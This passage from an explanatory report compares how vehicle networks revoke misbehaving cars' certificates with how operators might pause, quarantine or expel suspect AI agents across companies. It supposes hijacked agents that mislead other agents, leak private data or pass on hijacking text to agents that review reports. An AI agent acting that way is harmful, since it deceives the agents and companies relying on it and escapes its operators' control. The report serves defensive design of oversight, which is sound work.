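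*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a bad agent does $1,900 of harm an hour and pausing an honest one costs $100 an hour, the operator should pause any agent with more than a 5% chance of being bad. A detector's flag would therefore justify a pause even if ten of every eleven agents it flags are honest. The threshold is higher for an agent that many others depend on, because the cost of wrongly pausing it includes their lost work.

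Expulsion needs much stronger evidence. Once quarantine has stopped the harm, expelling the agent prevents little more in the short term, but undoing a mistaken expulsion takes longer. The vehicle remedies differ in the same way, as 5GAA describes:

| Vehicle remedy | Immediate effect | How the car returns |
|---|---|---|
| Stop issuing new certificates | None until the stored ones run out | The authority starts issuing them again |
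| Revoke some certificates | Others ignore messages signed with them | The car gets new certificates |
| Revoke all certificates from a set date | Others ignore all its messages | The car needs new linkage seeds, which takes much more work |
| Withhold activation codes | The car can't unlock its stored certificates for the next period | The authority sends a code, at little cost |

The original SCMS design had no way to undo a revocation. A revoked car had to go through something like a factory reset and enrol again. Activation codes avoid this and keep the revocation list shorter for other cars, but every car has to receive codes regularly, even when none is misbehaving.

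Operators of AI agents have a similar range of options:

| Measure for an agent | What it can still do | Cost if the agent is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Lower trust, so others check its claims | Use its own tools and mislead agents that don't check | Slower work |
| Read-only access | Read private data and send misleading messages | It can't finish tasks that change anything |
| Quarantine | Nothing outside its isolated environment | Its work stops until someone reviews the case |
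| Expulsion | Return under a new name, if identities are cheap | The team loses the agent and may have to replace it |

Lowering trust in an agent is suitable if it makes occasional errors, but it is a poor response to suspected hijacking because the agent keeps its tools. With read-only access, an agent can't delete files, but it can still leak data unless the operator also blocks outgoing messages. Another intermediate measure, from the design of vehicle platoons, is to move a suspect car to the back, where no other car relies on its messages.

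Sometimes the best response is to do nothing, which 5GAA suggests when receivers can easily filter out the false messages, or when the problem is mild, local or likely to end before the authority could act. It also gives an example severity scale that combines impact, difficulty of detection, and how widely and how long the problem occurs. Only five of the scale's 64 combinations rate as high. A false message that injures people on one stretch of road rates as medium, even if no single car could detect it. A scale like this may help an authority allocate repairs across a country, but it would be a poor guide for a platoon or a small team of agents, where all the harm is local.

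### Who should be able to remove another company's agent

When one company owns all the agents, it can pause any of them. Deciding whether to pause one is harder when a retailer's agent buys from a supplier's agent and a third company's agent arranges delivery. If the supplier's agent is suspected of causing harm, the supplier has the best records of what it did but loses sales by suspending it. The retailer sees the harm but might also use an accusation to get out of a contract.

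Car makers face the same conflict of interest. In 2022, 5GAA asked whether a manufacturer could programme its cars to report only rivals' vehicles, or to judge them by a stricter standard. It also asked who would oversee the misbehaviour authority, but did not answer either question.

The SCMS divides the power to revoke among several organisations, which limits the damage one dishonest organisation can do. The misbehaviour authority needs information from the certificate issuer, the registration authority and both linkage authorities before it can put a car on the revocation list. Brecht and colleagues strongly recommend that the certificate issuer and the linkage authorities demand proof that each request is authorised, limit how many they answer, and keep records for regular audits. Different publishers can keep separate lists for different groups of vehicles, so a compromised publisher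 can wrongly revoke only the vehicles in its own group.

A network of agents from several companies could divide the power to act against a suspect agent according to how much each measure affects others. Any company should be free to stop its own agents from accepting messages from the suspect, immediately and without permission. The platform that connects the agents could suspend the suspect from the whole network for a short time, such as an hour, and only an independent reviewer could extend the suspension. Expulsion could require two of three independent reviewers to agree, after the suspect's owner has seen the evidence and had a chance to answer it. Requiring two of three would prevent one corrupt reviewer from expelling an agent alone, while still allowing a decision when one reviewer is absent.

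No experiment described so far has tested this arrangement on AI agents. An obvious weakness is that a platform could keep renewing its short suspensions, so the rules would have to limit how often it can suspend the same agent on the same evidence.

An AI agent could help sort the reports, but it should not have the power to expel a member. The evidence in a report may include the text that hijacked the reported agent, and an agent that reads it could be hijacked too.
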